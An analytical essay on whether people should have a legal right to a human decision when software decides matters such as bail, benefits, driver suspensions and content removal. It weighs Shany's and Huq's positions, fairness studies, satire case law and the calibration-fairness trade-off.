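Only a person who made a decision can honestly admit to having made it. Suppose a manager lowers the score at which the software suspends drivers, in order to save money, and it then suspends an additional 50 honest drivers a month. The manager can admit to that choice. If a clerk confirms the suspensions at one a minute, the suspension letters carry the clerk's name, but the clerk is much less responsible than the manager. A rule requiring a human signature on every decision could therefore hold the wrong person responsible.

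The argument from responsibility mainly supports having a named person supervise the system, with the power to change it. Like the right to be heard, this argument also supports human review on request in disputed cases.

The need for a responsible person applies to more decisions than dignity or mercy does. If software wrongly licenses an unsafe taxi driver, the driver has no complaint, but an injured passenger will want to know who was responsible. Favourable decisions therefore need a responsible person as much as refusals do. Even trivial decisions can have a responsible person, because naming a manager takes almost no work, unlike reading every file.

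### Whether people feel wronged

If a human decision matters in itself, we would expect people to resent a machine's decision even when a human would have made the same decision. Researchers have tested this mostly by asking people to rate the fairness of decisions in hypothetical cases.

*"It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage"* (2018), an early study by Reuben Binns and colleagues, takes its title from a participant's complaint. Participants saw automated decisions about matters such as loans and insurance, explained in different styles. They worried about arbitrariness, about conclusions drawn from other people's behaviour, and about indignity. The style of explanation made a difference mainly when participants could compare several styles, so the study did not identify a best way to explain. Software made all the decisions, so the study also could not show whether participants would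 have minded less if a human had made them.

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) made that comparison in two experiments in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*. The US National Center for State Courts (NCSC, 2023) describes three of the scenarios: a consumer's claim for a refund on a damaged camera, a bail decision, and a sentence for manslaughter. The consumer or defendant lost in each. Participants rated proceedings before an AI judge as less fair than proceedings before a human one. This "human-AI fairness gap" narrowed if the AI judge held a hearing or if its decision was easier to interpret. Chen and colleagues think such measures might eliminate the gap.

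Participants apparently preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate and thorough. They were less concerned about whether the litigant could speak or whether the judge understood the litigant's perspective. This preference is weak evidence for a right to a human decision in itself, because people who only doubt the software's accuracy should drop their objection once it proves accurate. Chen and colleagues conclude that the public may not see the human advantage as irreducible.

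In a newer study, *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap*, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a human judge uses the software. Across two experiments, 7,651 participants rated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, an algorithm, or a human who had consulted an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. According to NJB's notice for a seminar on the research, *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap*, participants were randomly assigned a version, and the human judge's review was sometimes thorough and sometimes brief.

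Adding the human eliminated the gap, even when the human did very little. The gap closed completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among some others. Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern. Participants rated AI judges' decisions as significantly less fair, both in procedure and in how the judge treated people, but saw little difference between human judges and humans working with AI.

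These results are uncomfortable for advocates of the right, because many participants were satisfied with a judge who glanced at a recommendation and signed it, which gives the defendant little of what dignity, mercy or responsibility require. The results should also worry regulators, since a company could apparently make its suspensions seem fair by hiring people to approve them in seconds.

The participants were rating other people's cases, and might have been more critical of a brief review if they had faced prison themselves. Perceived fairness still matters in practice, because people are more willing to obey the law when they think its procedures are just. But if perfunctory human approval is enough to make a decision seem fair, perceived fairness is a poor guide to what people are entitled to.

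### The proposals

In *From digital rights to international human rights* (December 2023), Shany argued that the right to a human decision was "well on its way" to becoming a universal human right. It would be a new right, since Shany finds it hard to derive from privacy, free expression or due process.

On this account, a legal right becomes a human right when it belongs to everyone, nobody can lose it, and states have a duty to secure it. Advocates of new human rights have typically also offered a moral justification, an analysis of the problem, and evidence of broad political support. Shany thought that lawmakers had already supplied the justification and the analysis for this right, and that support was spreading. An African Union convention containing such a right had come into force in June 2023. Convention 108+, an updated Council of Europe treaty on data protection, had 31 of the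 38 ratifications it needed.

These texts agree less than their number suggests. Convention 108+ protects people from significant automated decisions made "without having his or her views taken into consideration", so software that could consider those views might comply. Shany (2023), in *The Case for a New Right to a Human Decision*, acknowledges that the laws differ on how much human involvement they require, and on whether they ban automated decisions, let people opt out, or let them appeal. Shany also calls the criteria for new rights "mostly descriptive", because they record how people have justified such rights in the past. A proposed right could therefore meet all of them and still be a bad idea.

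By 2025 Shany had included the right among seven proposed for a non-binding international bill of rights on AI. This version is stricter than the GDPR, whose exceptions for contracts, statutes and consent Shany considers too generous. It also covers automated recommendations that people routinely follow, much as the *SCHUFA* judgment does. It would probably not help the satirist, because losing one comment is minor compared with deportation or a refused operation. Some writers would rather protect irony and ambiguity directly.

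*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, lists the African Union, Canada, China, the EU, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay among those that have endorsed the right. It distinguishes three forms of the right, which differ in when a human becomes involved.

| Form of the right | When a person decides | What the affected person must do | Closest existing rule |
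|---|---|---|---|
| Contest the decision | After the software | Complain | UK GDPR, Articles 22A to 22D |
| Opt out | Before any outcome | Refuse the software in advance | California privacy rules, where the business offers no human appeal |
| Exclude machines | Before any outcome | Nothing | EU Platform Work Directive, on suspensions |

Like the Chinese rule, an opt-out helps only people who know about the software. Even they may not dare to use it, since a job applicant may suspect that refusing will annoy the employer. The third form is hard to apply because the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear and, according to the paper, will blur further. A law that kept machines out of judgments would have to specify whether it covered a judge like the Colombian one, who reached a conclusion and then pasted in ChatGPT's answers.

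The American endorsement has not lasted in its original form. In October 2022 the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Under its fifth principle, "human alternatives, consideration, and fallback", people should be able to opt out of automated systems "where appropriate" and reach a person who could quickly consider and remedy problems. The Blueprint was not binding, but in March 2024 the Biden administration gave federal agencies similar duties, including an opt-out where practicable.

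The Trump administration replaced those rules in April 2025. Under its version, agencies no longer have to offer an opt-out, but they must still offer timely human review and an appeal, when appropriate, to people affected by high-impact AI. The Blueprint is, as Shany writes, "now-abandoned", but part of its fifth principle survives in these rules. Human review probably costs agencies less than an opt-out, since only people who lose and object will ask for it.

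The Rathenau Institute, a Dutch body that studies the social effects of technology, first proposed a "right to meaningful human contact" in a 2017 report for the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly. The assembly then recommended that elderly and disabled people be able to choose contact with a human instead of a robot. Laulhé Shaelou and Razmetaeva would extend the right to other weighty situations, such as medical decisions, and use it to identify activities that machines could take over completely but should not. However, a right to human contact would not guarantee a human decision. A hospital could let software choose a treatment and still satisfy the right by sending a kind, well-informed nurse to explain it to the patient.

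*Automation Anxiety And a Right to Freedom from Automated Systems and AI* (Bhorat, 2023) proposes a much broader right, which would protect people's abilities to work, to know where the content they consume comes from, and to make their own decisions. Bhorat does not want to dismantle technology, and an earlier essay, *The Right To Be Free From Automation*, describes the right as "qualified". For automated decisions, it would mean human alternatives and opt-outs, and people would keep the final say over what affects them. Bhorat fears that communities that hand moral and political choices to machines will lose the practical judgement that comes from making those choices.

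But if a caseworker replaces the software, the caseworker gets the practice, and the claimant makes no more decisions than before. An agency therefore has a reason to keep some experienced decision-makers, especially in case the software fails, much as airlines need pilots who can still fly by hand. But it could do so by having staff decide one case in ten, and the claimants in the other nine would have no grounds for complaint.

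Critics doubt that the right is worth having in any of these forms. The American legal scholar Aziz Huq would replace it with a right to a well-made machine decision. In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) considers the reasons for the right, from accuracy to dignity, and concludes that it has "failed on all counts". Adam-Prassl would protect human agency by involving people "before, after, and above the loop". This might mean consulting workers before an employer buys the software, letting people contest its decisions afterwards, and supervising the system as a whole.

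Dignity, mercy and responsibility mostly support human review on request or human supervision of the system. Adam-Prassl's alternatives leave room for both, so the disagreement on these grounds is smaller than it sounds. But if role-reversibility entitles defendants to the judgment of their fellow citizens, a better way to contest a computer's verdict does not meet that entitlement.

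## Proposed rights to ambiguity, irony and fiction

A right to a human decision might not help the satirist even if it covered single comments, because a human moderator also has to either treat the comment as hate speech or leave it alone. Some writers object to having to make that choice. A classifier gives each post one label and a credit model gives each borrower one score, but people often mean two things at once and describe themselves differently to a bank and to a friend. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* (2020) describes how Twitter enforced its self-harm rules against sarcastic remarks in 2018, and raises the question of whether platforms must "take all content literally".

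Humans take jokes literally too. In 2010 an English court convicted Paul Chambers of sending a menacing message after he jokingly threatened in a tweet to blow a snowbound airport "sky high" unless it reopened in time for his trip. The High Court quashed the conviction two years later. English defamation law even requires the judge to fix one meaning for words that readers took in several ways. Software mainly increases the scale of misreading, because a classifier that cannot recognise a type of joke will misjudge it wherever it appears rather than in a single case.

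Neither a right to ambiguity nor a right to irony is an established legal right, and neither phrase seems to have a recognised advocate. The nearest proposals concern fiction, opacity, the "incomputable self" and a right to break the law. Most of them need some reworking before a court could apply them.

### Fiction and the incomputable self

The Dutch privacy scholar Bart van der Sloot comes closest to proposing a set of such rights. Van der Sloot's *From Autonomy to Ambiguity* (2026) has chapters on rights to ecology, porosity, contextuality, fiction, friction and dependency. The book challenges the assumption, common in data protection law, that people will act rationally if they are given information about their data and control over it. In *Why the law needs a more realistic view of the human mind*, an article about the book, van der Sloot argues that people are inconsistent and give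 their lives coherence through stories about who they are, which omit some things and distort others. When a bank classifies a person as high risk, or a platform infers a sexual orientation that the person does not recognise, someone has to decide "which version of reality should prevail".

A right to fiction would let people "preserve the narrative coherence of their identities", so it concerns life stories more than novels. Van der Sloot finds precedents in the medical right not to know, which lets patients decline information about their own health, and in the rules against unsolicited messages. On that model, the person described by the data would hold the right, and anyone with the data would have a duty not to confront them with unwanted conclusions. A fitness app would breach it by telling a user, unasked, that their sleep suggests depression. The obvious remedy would be an order to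 stop, perhaps with compensation.

This argument hardly bears on what the bank may do without telling the borrower. A borrower who would rather not know their score is still refused the loan, and the customer in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* went to court to get more information. If the right instead obliged the bank to accept the borrower's own story, other customers would pay for the resulting defaults. The argument also does little for the satirist, who wants readers to get the joke and has no self-image to protect from the facts.

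*Privacy as Protection of the Incomputable Self* (Hildebrandt, 2019) offers a more general argument, based on the philosopher George Herbert Mead's distinction between the "I" who speaks and acts and the "me" that other people describe. Anyone who tries to describe their own "I" only produces another "me", and a data profile also captures only a "me". People's sense of themselves develops in response to how others address them, but because language is ambiguous, they can always resist a particular description.

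Hildebrandt uses "incomputable" to mean that anyone can compute a person's interactions "in multiple ways", each of which yields a different identity. The term does not mean that some small core of a person lies beyond the reach of data. A ride-hailing company might rank a driver among the worst 5% by how far trips exceed the shortest route, but among the best 10% by passenger complaints. Both calculations could be correct, and the company could not tell from either one which to use when it looks for fraud.

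The profile can harm drivers even when it is correct. If the company gives only short trips to drivers with a record of long detours, they cannot build up a record of honest long trips, and the profile becomes harder to escape. Hildebrandt's remedy is "agonistic machine learning", in which the people a system will affect help design it and can dispute what it predicts, which data it uses, and how its makers measure accuracy. This makes the right partly collective. Developers would have to give drivers a say before launch, and a company that chose the detour measure without consulting them would be in breach. A court could order the company to start again, though a driver it had already suspended would need something quicker.

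The argument about "I" and "me" applies to a caseworker's file as much as to a profile, so it doesn't support requiring human decision-makers. It better supports preventing one description of a person from becoming the only one. With the same aim, *Data identity* (2022) treats privacy as a right to influence one's own identity, and WACC's *Temporal selves under siege* treats it as a right to "becoming". "Influence" seems the right word, because a driver can fairly ask for a hearing about their honesty but cannot have the final say on it.

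### Opacity and perfect enforcement

Édouard Glissant, a poet and philosopher from Martinique, demanded a "right to opacity" for everyone in *Poetics of Relation* (1990). He had in mind the colonial history in which Europeans claimed to understand other peoples by measuring them against European standards. He thought people could live and work together without making themselves transparent to one another.

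Glissant proposed no law or remedy to accompany his right to opacity. A legal version might limit what institutions can make people explain, for example by forbidding an agency to demand an account of a claimant's private life that it does not need. But an agency cannot pay a disability benefit without learning about the disability. An exception for everything relevant to eligibility would leave a rule much like the GDPR's, which limits organisations to the data they need for their purpose. Opacity is more useful as a warning about remedies that require people to explain themselves.

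In *The right to break the law?* (2023), Leiden law professor Bart Custers argues that technology that makes rules impossible to break can bypass legislators and courts and leave almost no room for civil disobedience, so that bad laws become harder to challenge and the legal system stops developing. Rosa Parks could refuse to give up her bus seat in Montgomery in 1955 because only a driver and the police enforced the rule. A turnstile that assigned seats by race would have made her refusal impossible.

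The proposed right would require the state to leave people physically able to disobey the law, though they could still be punished afterwards, with a penalty they could contest in court. A technical barrier that no one could get round or challenge would breach the right, and a court could order the authorities to remove it. An upload filter is the clearest example for speech. If it blocks an ironic comment, nobody prosecutes the author, so no judge considers whether the rule is too broad. Like the objections to prior restraints, the right favours publishing first and judging later, whether or not a human does the judging. However, hardly anyone wants to give that leeway to people who share images of child abuse.

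### How far the law already protects irony

European human rights law protects satire quite strongly, but the protection usually comes late. In *Vereinigung Bildender Künstler v. Austria* (2007), Austrian courts had banned a gallery from showing a painting of politicians and other public figures in sexual poses. Nine years after the exhibition closed, the European Court of Human Rights found the ban disproportionate, since satire is a form of social commentary that exaggerates and distorts to provoke.

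*Nikowitz and Verlagsgruppe News GmbH v. Austria*, a less famous case from the same year, is more useful for the ironic post. A magazine mocked the fuss over a champion skier's injured leg by inventing a rival's thoughts, including the hope that the champion would break the other leg too. The Austrian courts found this defamatory, partly because a hasty reader might take the invented thoughts as real. The Strasbourg court disagreed. Irony therefore does not lose its protection just because some readers miss it, and the same principle would be sensible for classifiers.

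The Court has been less protective of jokes that it thought carried the same message as a serious statement. In *Leroy v. France* (2008), it accepted a fine for a cartoon of the World Trade Center attack published two days after the event. The caption adapted an advertising slogan to suggest that everyone had dreamed of the attack. In *M'Bala M'Bala v. France* (2015), a comedian brought a Holocaust denier on stage to receive a mock prize, and the Court refused to treat the performance as protected expression at all.

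It is hard to extract a test from these judgments. *Laughing Matters* (Godioli, Young and Fiori, 2022) uses linguistics and literary theory to examine ten Strasbourg cases on humour and hate speech from 2004 to 2022, and *Humor and Free Speech* (Godioli and Young, 2023) compares 81 humour cases from around the world. Linguists usually define humour as "non-bona-fide communication", meaning that the speaker is not simply conveying information (Godioli and Young, 2024, *Humor and Satire Case Law*), so a judge who asks only whether a statement is true will miss its point. *Irreverence Intended* (Hussain and Sanghi, 2022) finds no consistent criteria for satire in the Court's case law and questions the Court's reliance on the speaker's intent. Humour researchers have now written a toolkit to help judges with such cases (Strasbourg Observers, 2025). Moderators presumably need such help even more,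 because they have seconds to decide and judges have months.

German constitutional law comes closest to an actual right to ambiguity. In 1995 the Federal Constitutional Court overturned convictions of pacifists who had declared that "soldiers are murderers". The lower courts had read this as an insult to members of the German army, but the Court held that they should first have given convincing reasons for ruling out other readings, such as a general condemnation of killing in war. In the *Stolpe* decision of 2005, however, the Court limited this rule to sanctions for what someone has already said. If a claimant only wants to prevent future statements, the speaker can be expected to make their meaning clear.

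Platform removals resemble both punishments and injunctions, because they punish a past statement and also stop people from reading it in future. If courts treated a removal like an injunction, the satirist would have to clarify the comment, perhaps by adding that the Armenian genocide did happen, which would make it safe from removal but no longer funny.

EU platform law covers satire in much less detail. The DSA never mentions it, as Enarsson (2025) points out in *The Disinformation Dilemma*. The code of conduct on disinformation, which became part of the DSA framework in July 2025, excludes satire and parody from its definition of disinformation. But the largest platforms must also reduce the risks that disinformation poses to elections, and the same fake video of a candidate can be satire or deliberate deception depending on who posts it. Enarsson distinguishes the two by intent. The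 code doesn't specify how platforms should establish intent, even though fully automated systems made 52% of the largest platforms' moderation decisions in the first half of 2025.

Under the EU AI Act, anyone who uses AI to make a deepfake (a realistic fake image, video or recording) must normally disclose this. If the work is "evidently" artistic, satirical or fictional, they may do so in a way that does not spoil it. This helps people whose satire is obvious, but not those whose irony is unclear, who most need protection.

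### Three rules a legislature could write

The works on fiction, incomputability and opacity, together with the case law, suggest three separate rules. The works do not contain draft statutes, so the versions below are reconstructions.

| Rule | Who holds it | Who owes what | What breaches it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful reading | The speaker | Courts and platforms must give doubtful speech its lawful reading | Removing a post without ruling out a plausible lawful reading | Restore the post and cancel any penalty |
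| Right to be asked | The speaker | Whoever restricts speech must ask what it meant and consider the answer | Penalising someone without asking, or ignoring the answer | Lift the penalty and decide again |
| Contested inference | The person described | Whoever uses a disputed inference must mark it as disputed and check it before relying on it | Acting on it, or passing it on, as established fact | Correct or delete it, and reconsider decisions that relied on it |

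A lawful-reading rule would have settled the "Two buttons" case more easily. A minority of the Oversight Board doubted the user's intent, but under this rule such doubt is a reason to leave the comment up, so all its members should have voted to restore it.

The rule would leave some sincere hate speech online. If software accurately gives each of 100 posts a 70% chance of being sincere hate speech, 70 are sincere and 30 are ironic. A platform that removes whatever is more likely than not to be hateful will remove all 100. If a 30% chance of irony counts as a plausible lawful reading, all 100 stay, including the 70 that harm their targets. As with filter settings, the acceptable number of errors depends on the possible harm, so a legislature would have to require stronger doubt for threats than for crude insults. Better information about the speaker and the conversation would also reduce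 errors by separating the sincere posts from the ironic ones.

This rule does not require a human decision-maker. A platform could apply it by raising the confidence threshold at which its software removes a post, or by having a language model set out the best lawful reading of a post before deciding whether to act on it. Whether either method would protect satirists depends on how well the software recognises irony.

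**The right to be asked** applies the right to be heard to the meaning of what a person said. It has some support in the European Court of Human Rights' case law on political speech. Enarsson cites *Kwiecień v. Poland* and *Kita v. Poland*, in which Polish courts had found political statements untrue without considering why the applicants made them. The European Court found a violation of Article 10 in both cases.

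Meta already offers something similar. In the "Two buttons" decision, the Oversight Board recommended letting users say in an appeal that their post fell under an exception to the hate speech policy, and giving such appeals priority for human review. The Board later reported that Meta had introduced an option of this kind. In February 2024, users appealed against more than seven million removals under the hate speech rules. About eight in ten used the option to add context, and one in three of those said the post was a joke.

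That is nearly 1.9 million claimed jokes in a month. Many of the claims were surely false or irrelevant, so a claim alone cannot decide the appeal. Yet the number is manageable. At ten minutes each, about 1,900 full-time reviewers could read them all, far fewer than Facebook would need to review every flagged post before removing it. Software could read the answers too. The argument for using a person at this stage is the same as for any other disputed decision, that somebody identifiable should stand by the outcome.

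Asking users what they meant before removing a post has the same drawback as requiring a prior human decision, and asking them afterwards is an appeal. Germany's copyright law offers an alternative by letting users flag a parody when they upload it. An ironist may feel that having to label a post as irony spoils it, though the label could at least be hidden from readers.

Glissant's warning also applies here. To save the comment, its author would have to tell an American company in writing that the comment mocks the Turkish government's denial of the genocide. Turkish prosecutors have charged writers, including the novelist Orhan Pamuk, for speaking about the genocide. A right to be asked should therefore include a right not to answer, and silence should not count as an admission.

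**Contested inferences** are the part of the problem that existing law handles best. Under the GDPR, people can have inaccurate data about themselves corrected. If they dispute the data's accuracy, they can also require the organisation to stop using it for most purposes while it checks, though it can still use the data to protect someone else's rights. US credit reporting law is similar. An agency normally has 30 days to investigate a dispute, must delete what it cannot verify, and must let the consumer add a statement to the file if the dispute continues.

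Under this rule, Facebook could keep the satirist's comment offline while it considers the matter, but it could not count the removal towards suspending the account or let another system treat the author as a genocide denier. Software can do this freezing and marking without a human. Checking the inference may require a person, because somebody has to look at evidence that the original system did not have.

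This rule works badly for predictions. "This driver faked a trip" is either true or false, but a borrower who repays has not shown that an estimated 20% risk of default was wrong. If every borrower could freeze an unfavourable score by disputing it, lenders would refuse those borrowers anyway or raise everyone's rates. The rule should therefore cover claims about what someone has done, believes or is. For predictions, it could instead require lenders to present the score as an estimate about people with similar data, and to let the borrower correct the data behind it. This is less than van der Sloot seems to want, but it does not make the person's version of reality binding on everyone else.

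### Irony as a cover for abuse

An obvious weakness of the lawful-reading rule is that people can create doubt on purpose. In its style guide, leaked in 2017, the American neo-Nazi website the Daily Stormer told contributors that outsiders should not be able to tell whether they were joking. Others have used brand names such as Google and Skittle as code for ethnic and religious groups. *Humour as an online safety issue* (Matamoros-Fernández, Bartolo and Troynar, 2023) finds that platforms often take down harmless humour while failing to moderate humour that spreads division and hate. Enarsson warns that satire can become a loophole for disinformation.

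This objection is partly right, so the rule has to distinguish irony from joking. An ironic speaker means something other than the literal words, often the opposite, while someone who is "only joking" may mean exactly what the words convey and want no consequences for it. A slur followed by a laughing face, for example, has no second, lawful meaning. Meta's satire exception draws roughly this line by protecting a post only if the user mocks the offensive element or attributes it to someone else to criticise it. The "Two buttons" comment qualifies because it ridicules the government to which it attributes the two statements, but the comedian's mock prize would not, because the show honoured the Holocaust denier.

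Some cases will still be doubtful, especially if the author is anonymous and has posted nothing else. A platform can reasonably consider an author's earlier posts, and someone who has sincerely denied the genocide ten times has a weak claim to irony on the eleventh. But this requires keeping and interpreting a history of what each user has said, so protecting irony well may involve more of the profiling that Hildebrandt and van der Sloot worry about. A legislature could limit this profiling by letting platforms consult only the surrounding thread unless the user asks them to look further.

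Law does need settled categories, as the other objection says, since a court must convict or acquit and a bank must lend or refuse. But these decisions don't require a crude reading of what people say. In *Stocker v Stocker* (2019), a woman had written on Facebook that her former husband "tried to strangle" her. The trial judge consulted a dictionary and concluded that she was accusing him of attempted murder. The UK Supreme Court kept the rule that words have one meaning in defamation law, but held that the judge should have asked how an ordinary Facebook user would understand them. That reader would have thought she meant he had grabbed her by the throat.

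Classifying a comment for one purpose also need not settle other questions about it. A moderator can decide that a comment breaks a platform's rules without establishing what its author believes, just as a lender can refuse a loan without establishing that the applicant is unreliable. This distinction matters most when records move between institutions. Since 2019, for example, the US State Department has asked most visa applicants for their social media accounts. An official who finds a removed joke there should learn that a platform removed it and whether the author disputed the removal, but should not have to accept the platform's interpretation.

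## The case for a right to a better decision instead

Suppose judges wrongly jail 80 of every 1,000 people awaiting trial, and software would wrongly jail only 50 without releasing more people who then miss their trial. Under a right to a human decision, judges would wrongly jail 30 more people per 1,000, and it is hard to say what those people would gain from the right.

Aziz Huq, a law professor in Chicago, makes this case most fully in *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020). He examines the possible justifications for a right to a human decision and concludes that none supports it in general. The article covers only decisions by the state, so it applies more directly to the welfare agency than to Uber.

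### Huq's objections

Huq argues that software usually makes fewer mistakes than humans, at least when it predicts something measurable from plenty of past cases, so the hope of avoiding mistakes is usually a weak reason to require a human in those cases. In a study of domestic violence arraignments that Huq cites, about 20% of the people judges released offended again, and the researchers estimated that a model could have cut this to 10%. In 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to abandon a highly effective program for finding defective water pipes, and the human method that replaced it found far fewer. Software has improved a great deal since then, so its advantage is probably larger now.

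Some people want to take part in a decision even if doing so doesn't change the outcome. Huq doubts that the law protects this interest. American defendants have a constitutional right to a lawyer, but their lawyer then mostly takes part for them. Huq also expects some people to find a machine's decision less humiliating than a human's, a preference that Shany would largely respect. But Huq admits in a footnote to having no complete answer to those who believe a state's legitimacy depends on people taking part personally. This gap is significant because the argument from role-reversibility rests on a similar belief about self-rule.

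A more practical argument for human review is that the affected person may have information the software lacks. Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman, was refused federal housing assistance after an automated background check wrongly flagged her, and the mistake came to light only because one person took the trouble to look into it. Huq answers that people with bad cases appeal too. Suppose an agency refuses 1,000 applicants, 100 of them wrongly. Forty of those 100 appeal, and so do 200 of the 900 it rightly refused. A reviewer who accepts 75% of the good appeals and 15% of the bad ones corrects 30 errors and makes 30 new ones. Huq also expects richer and better-educated people to appeal more often, so the benefits would go largely to them.

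The strength of Huq's point depends on how much harm each error does. It is strong when housing is scarce, because every place given to an undeserving applicant is denied to a needy family. It is weaker for the suspended driver, because a company that reinstates a cheat loses only some inflated fares.

Huq would rather repair the software, because better data helps everyone the old data misrepresented, while an appeal helps one person and lets the agency keep a bad system. But the two options are not entirely separate, since appeals are one way an agency learns that its data is bad. Huq accepts that individual reviews may have some diagnostic value.

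Huq notes that officials often give no reasons for their decisions, as when the US Supreme Court declines to hear a case. This weakens the argument that a human must decide because the state may owe people reasons, which software can't give. The designers of software do have reasons for their choices, but they make those choices long before any particular decision.

Huq takes more seriously the complaint that statistics about similar people fail to treat someone as an individual. Huq sees no problem with using such statistics for predictions, but thinks punishing a past act is different. Huq's example is a laptop whose screen is blue nine-tenths of the time. Someone who guesses that it was blue at noon is probably right but, unlike someone who looked, would have said the same if it had been red. Similarly, if a company suspends a driver only because 90% of drivers with such trips are cheating,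 it would have suspended an honest driver too, so the threat of suspension gives nobody a reason to be honest. Huq says that deterrence is the state's interest and not the individual's. That seems wrong, since honest people have an interest in being able to avoid punishment by behaving well. But the remedy is to examine evidence about the particular trip, and, as Huq points out, software can do that too.

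Huq grants that using human decision-makers can have useful side effects, such as limiting how often an army uses lethal drones or keeping legal rules open to change. An individual right is a poor way to secure these benefits, because it works only when someone happens to invoke it.

Huq still rules out software where data is lacking, where nobody can define what to predict, and where the decision has a moral element. In 2020 Huq saw no prospect of software handling moral questions in the foreseeable future. Language models now routinely write reasoned answers to such questions, so software's technical limits are no longer a strong reason to exclude it from moral decisions. Anyone who wants to keep that exclusion will need a moral argument of the kind Huq rejects.

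### What a well-calibrated decision is

Huq's alternative is a "right to a well-calibrated machine decision". The software must not rely on flawed training data, must meet the industry's usual standards of performance, and must respect due process, privacy and equality. Statisticians use "calibrated" more narrowly, to mean that predicted and actual frequencies match, so a score can be calibrated in their sense without meeting Huq's standard.

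If software gives 1,000 defendants a 20% risk of missing their trials and its scores are calibrated, about 200 of them would miss trial and 800 would turn up, but the score does not identify which ones. A court that jails all 1,000 therefore jails about 800 people unnecessarily. Even a calibrated score can be useless. If 20% of all defendants miss their trials, a program that gives everyone a score of 20% is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help the court decide whom to release.

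A calibrated score can also produce far more errors for one group than for another. Suppose that 250 of these 1,000 people belong to group A and 750 to group B, and that each group has 1,000 members in total. The software gives everyone else in the two groups a 60% risk, and the court jails them and releases the rest.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Scored 60% and jailed | 750 | 250 |
| Jailed, but would have turned up | 300 | 100 |
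| Scored 20% and released | 250 | 750 |
| Released, and miss their trial | 50 | 150 |
| Share of those who would turn up whom the court jails | 300 of 500 (60%) | 100 of 700 (14%) |
| Share of those who would miss trial whom the court releases | 50 of 500 (10%) | 150 of 300 (50%) |

A score means the same thing in both groups, since 60% of the people scored at 60% in either group would miss their trial. Yet a reliable member of group A is about four times as likely to go to jail as a reliable member of group B.

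Better programming would not remove this conflict. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) discusses an identity, published by Alexandra Chouldechova in 2017, that holds for any method of sorting people into two classes:

false positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − false negative rate)

Here *p* is the group's base rate, the share of its members who would miss trial, which is 50% in group A and 30% in group B. PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of jailed people who would have missed trial, which is 60% in both groups. The false positive and false negative rates are in the last two rows of the table. The formula gives a false positive rate of 1 × 0.67 × 0.9, or 60%, for group A and 0.43 × 0.67 × 0.5, or 14%, for group B. If base rates differ and PPV is equal, at least one of the error rates has to differ, unless the predictions are perfect. *Inherent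 Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proved a closely related result.

The identity also applies to judges, because a judge deciding on bail sorts people into two classes. Huq concludes that going back to humans would keep the unequal errors and add more. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) lends this some support, finding that accuracy and fairness between groups are "complements rather than substitutes" for calibrated models.

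Huq's right would also be enforced differently from most rights. In Psyche's *When a machine does you wrong, what should you do*, Huq prefers mandatory audits or an ombudsman to individual lawsuits. *Constitutional Rights in the Machine-Learning State*, Huq's companion article, proposes combining regulation in advance with lawsuits on behalf of many people. Auditors would ask how many errors a system makes, who suffers them, and whether its designers could have done better with the best available technology.

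Michigan's MiDAS system would certainly have failed a test of accuracy. Between 2013 and 2015 it flagged 40,195 unemployment claims as fraudulent, and about 85% of those flags, some 34,000, were false. In the same period, about 44% of the fraud findings that staff made while working with the system were false, which Huq calls not much better than flipping a coin. The comparison is unfair to the staff, because if 85% of flagged claims are honest, someone who confirms flags by tossing a coin will still be wrong about 85% of the people they accuse. Reducing that to 44% takes judgement, unless the staff had easier cases.

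### The costs of insisting on a human

In *A Right to a Better Decision* (The Regulatory Review, 2024), Cary Coglianese endorses Huq's conclusion and adds that any claim for human decisions has to rest on a comparison with automated ones. Software makes mistakes and is often hard to understand, but the same is true of officials. If the software does better on the points that matter, Coglianese sees at least an initial case against a right to a human decision.

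Human discretion can make decisions less consistent. In 2005 the US Supreme Court made the federal sentencing guidelines advisory, when they had previously been a binding formula. Huq cites research finding that differences between judges then doubled, so that a defendant assigned a harsh judge could receive a sentence six months longer. Judges may have been considering circumstances that the formula left out, but that would not explain why sentences depended so much on which judge heard the case. Some studies also found that racial gaps between similar defendants widened, which suggests that prejudice had more influence on sentences. But the guidelines were simple rules written by people, so this evidence supports consistent rules more than it supports machine learning.

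Delay is another drawback of human decisions. Coglianese points out that people can wait years for an American agency to decide their case, and that officials may then treat them perfunctorily. Many might prefer a quick automated answer, and Coglianese suggests that calls for a right to a human decision could eventually give way to calls for a right to an automated one. As evidence, Coglianese notes that eBay customers who use its automated dispute tool are more inclined to return to the site than customers who never have a dispute. This evidence is weak because people who trade a lot have both more disputes and more reason to come back. An unhappy eBay customer can also shop elsewhere, unlike a benefit claimant. But the prediction fits the finding by Chen and colleagues that people preferred human judges mainly because they expected them to be more accurate.

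People with money and influence still tend to get human service. Levesque (2024) calls this "analog privilege" and describes human lawyers for the well-off and human content review for a select few, while everyone else gets software. The privileged may know that humans decide better, or that humans are easier to persuade, which is roughly what Huq fears about appeals.

Requiring human oversight can also make a bad system look safe. Green (2021) warns that such policies give "a false sense of security" and let agencies and software vendors avoid responsibility for the harm the system causes. Green would instead make an agency justify its use of an algorithm, show evidence that its proposed human oversight works, and obtain democratic approval before using the algorithm.

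### Human agency by other means

Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor who concludes that the right to a human decision has failed to achieve its own aims, is less concerned with error rates than with people's control over decisions. In *Should we ban automated decisions?*, Adams-Prassl (2025) argues that one rule cannot suit lending, health care, welfare and work, because it will be either too general for courts to apply consistently or too detailed to make sense in every field. European regulators and courts still contradict one another about what "solely automated" means, and Adams-Prassl thinks *SCHUFA* made this worse. A broad rule also tends to defeat its own purpose. Adams-Prassl and colleagues warn in a 2023 blueprint that if the law requires a human for a large share of decisions, staff will probably approve most of them without much thought.

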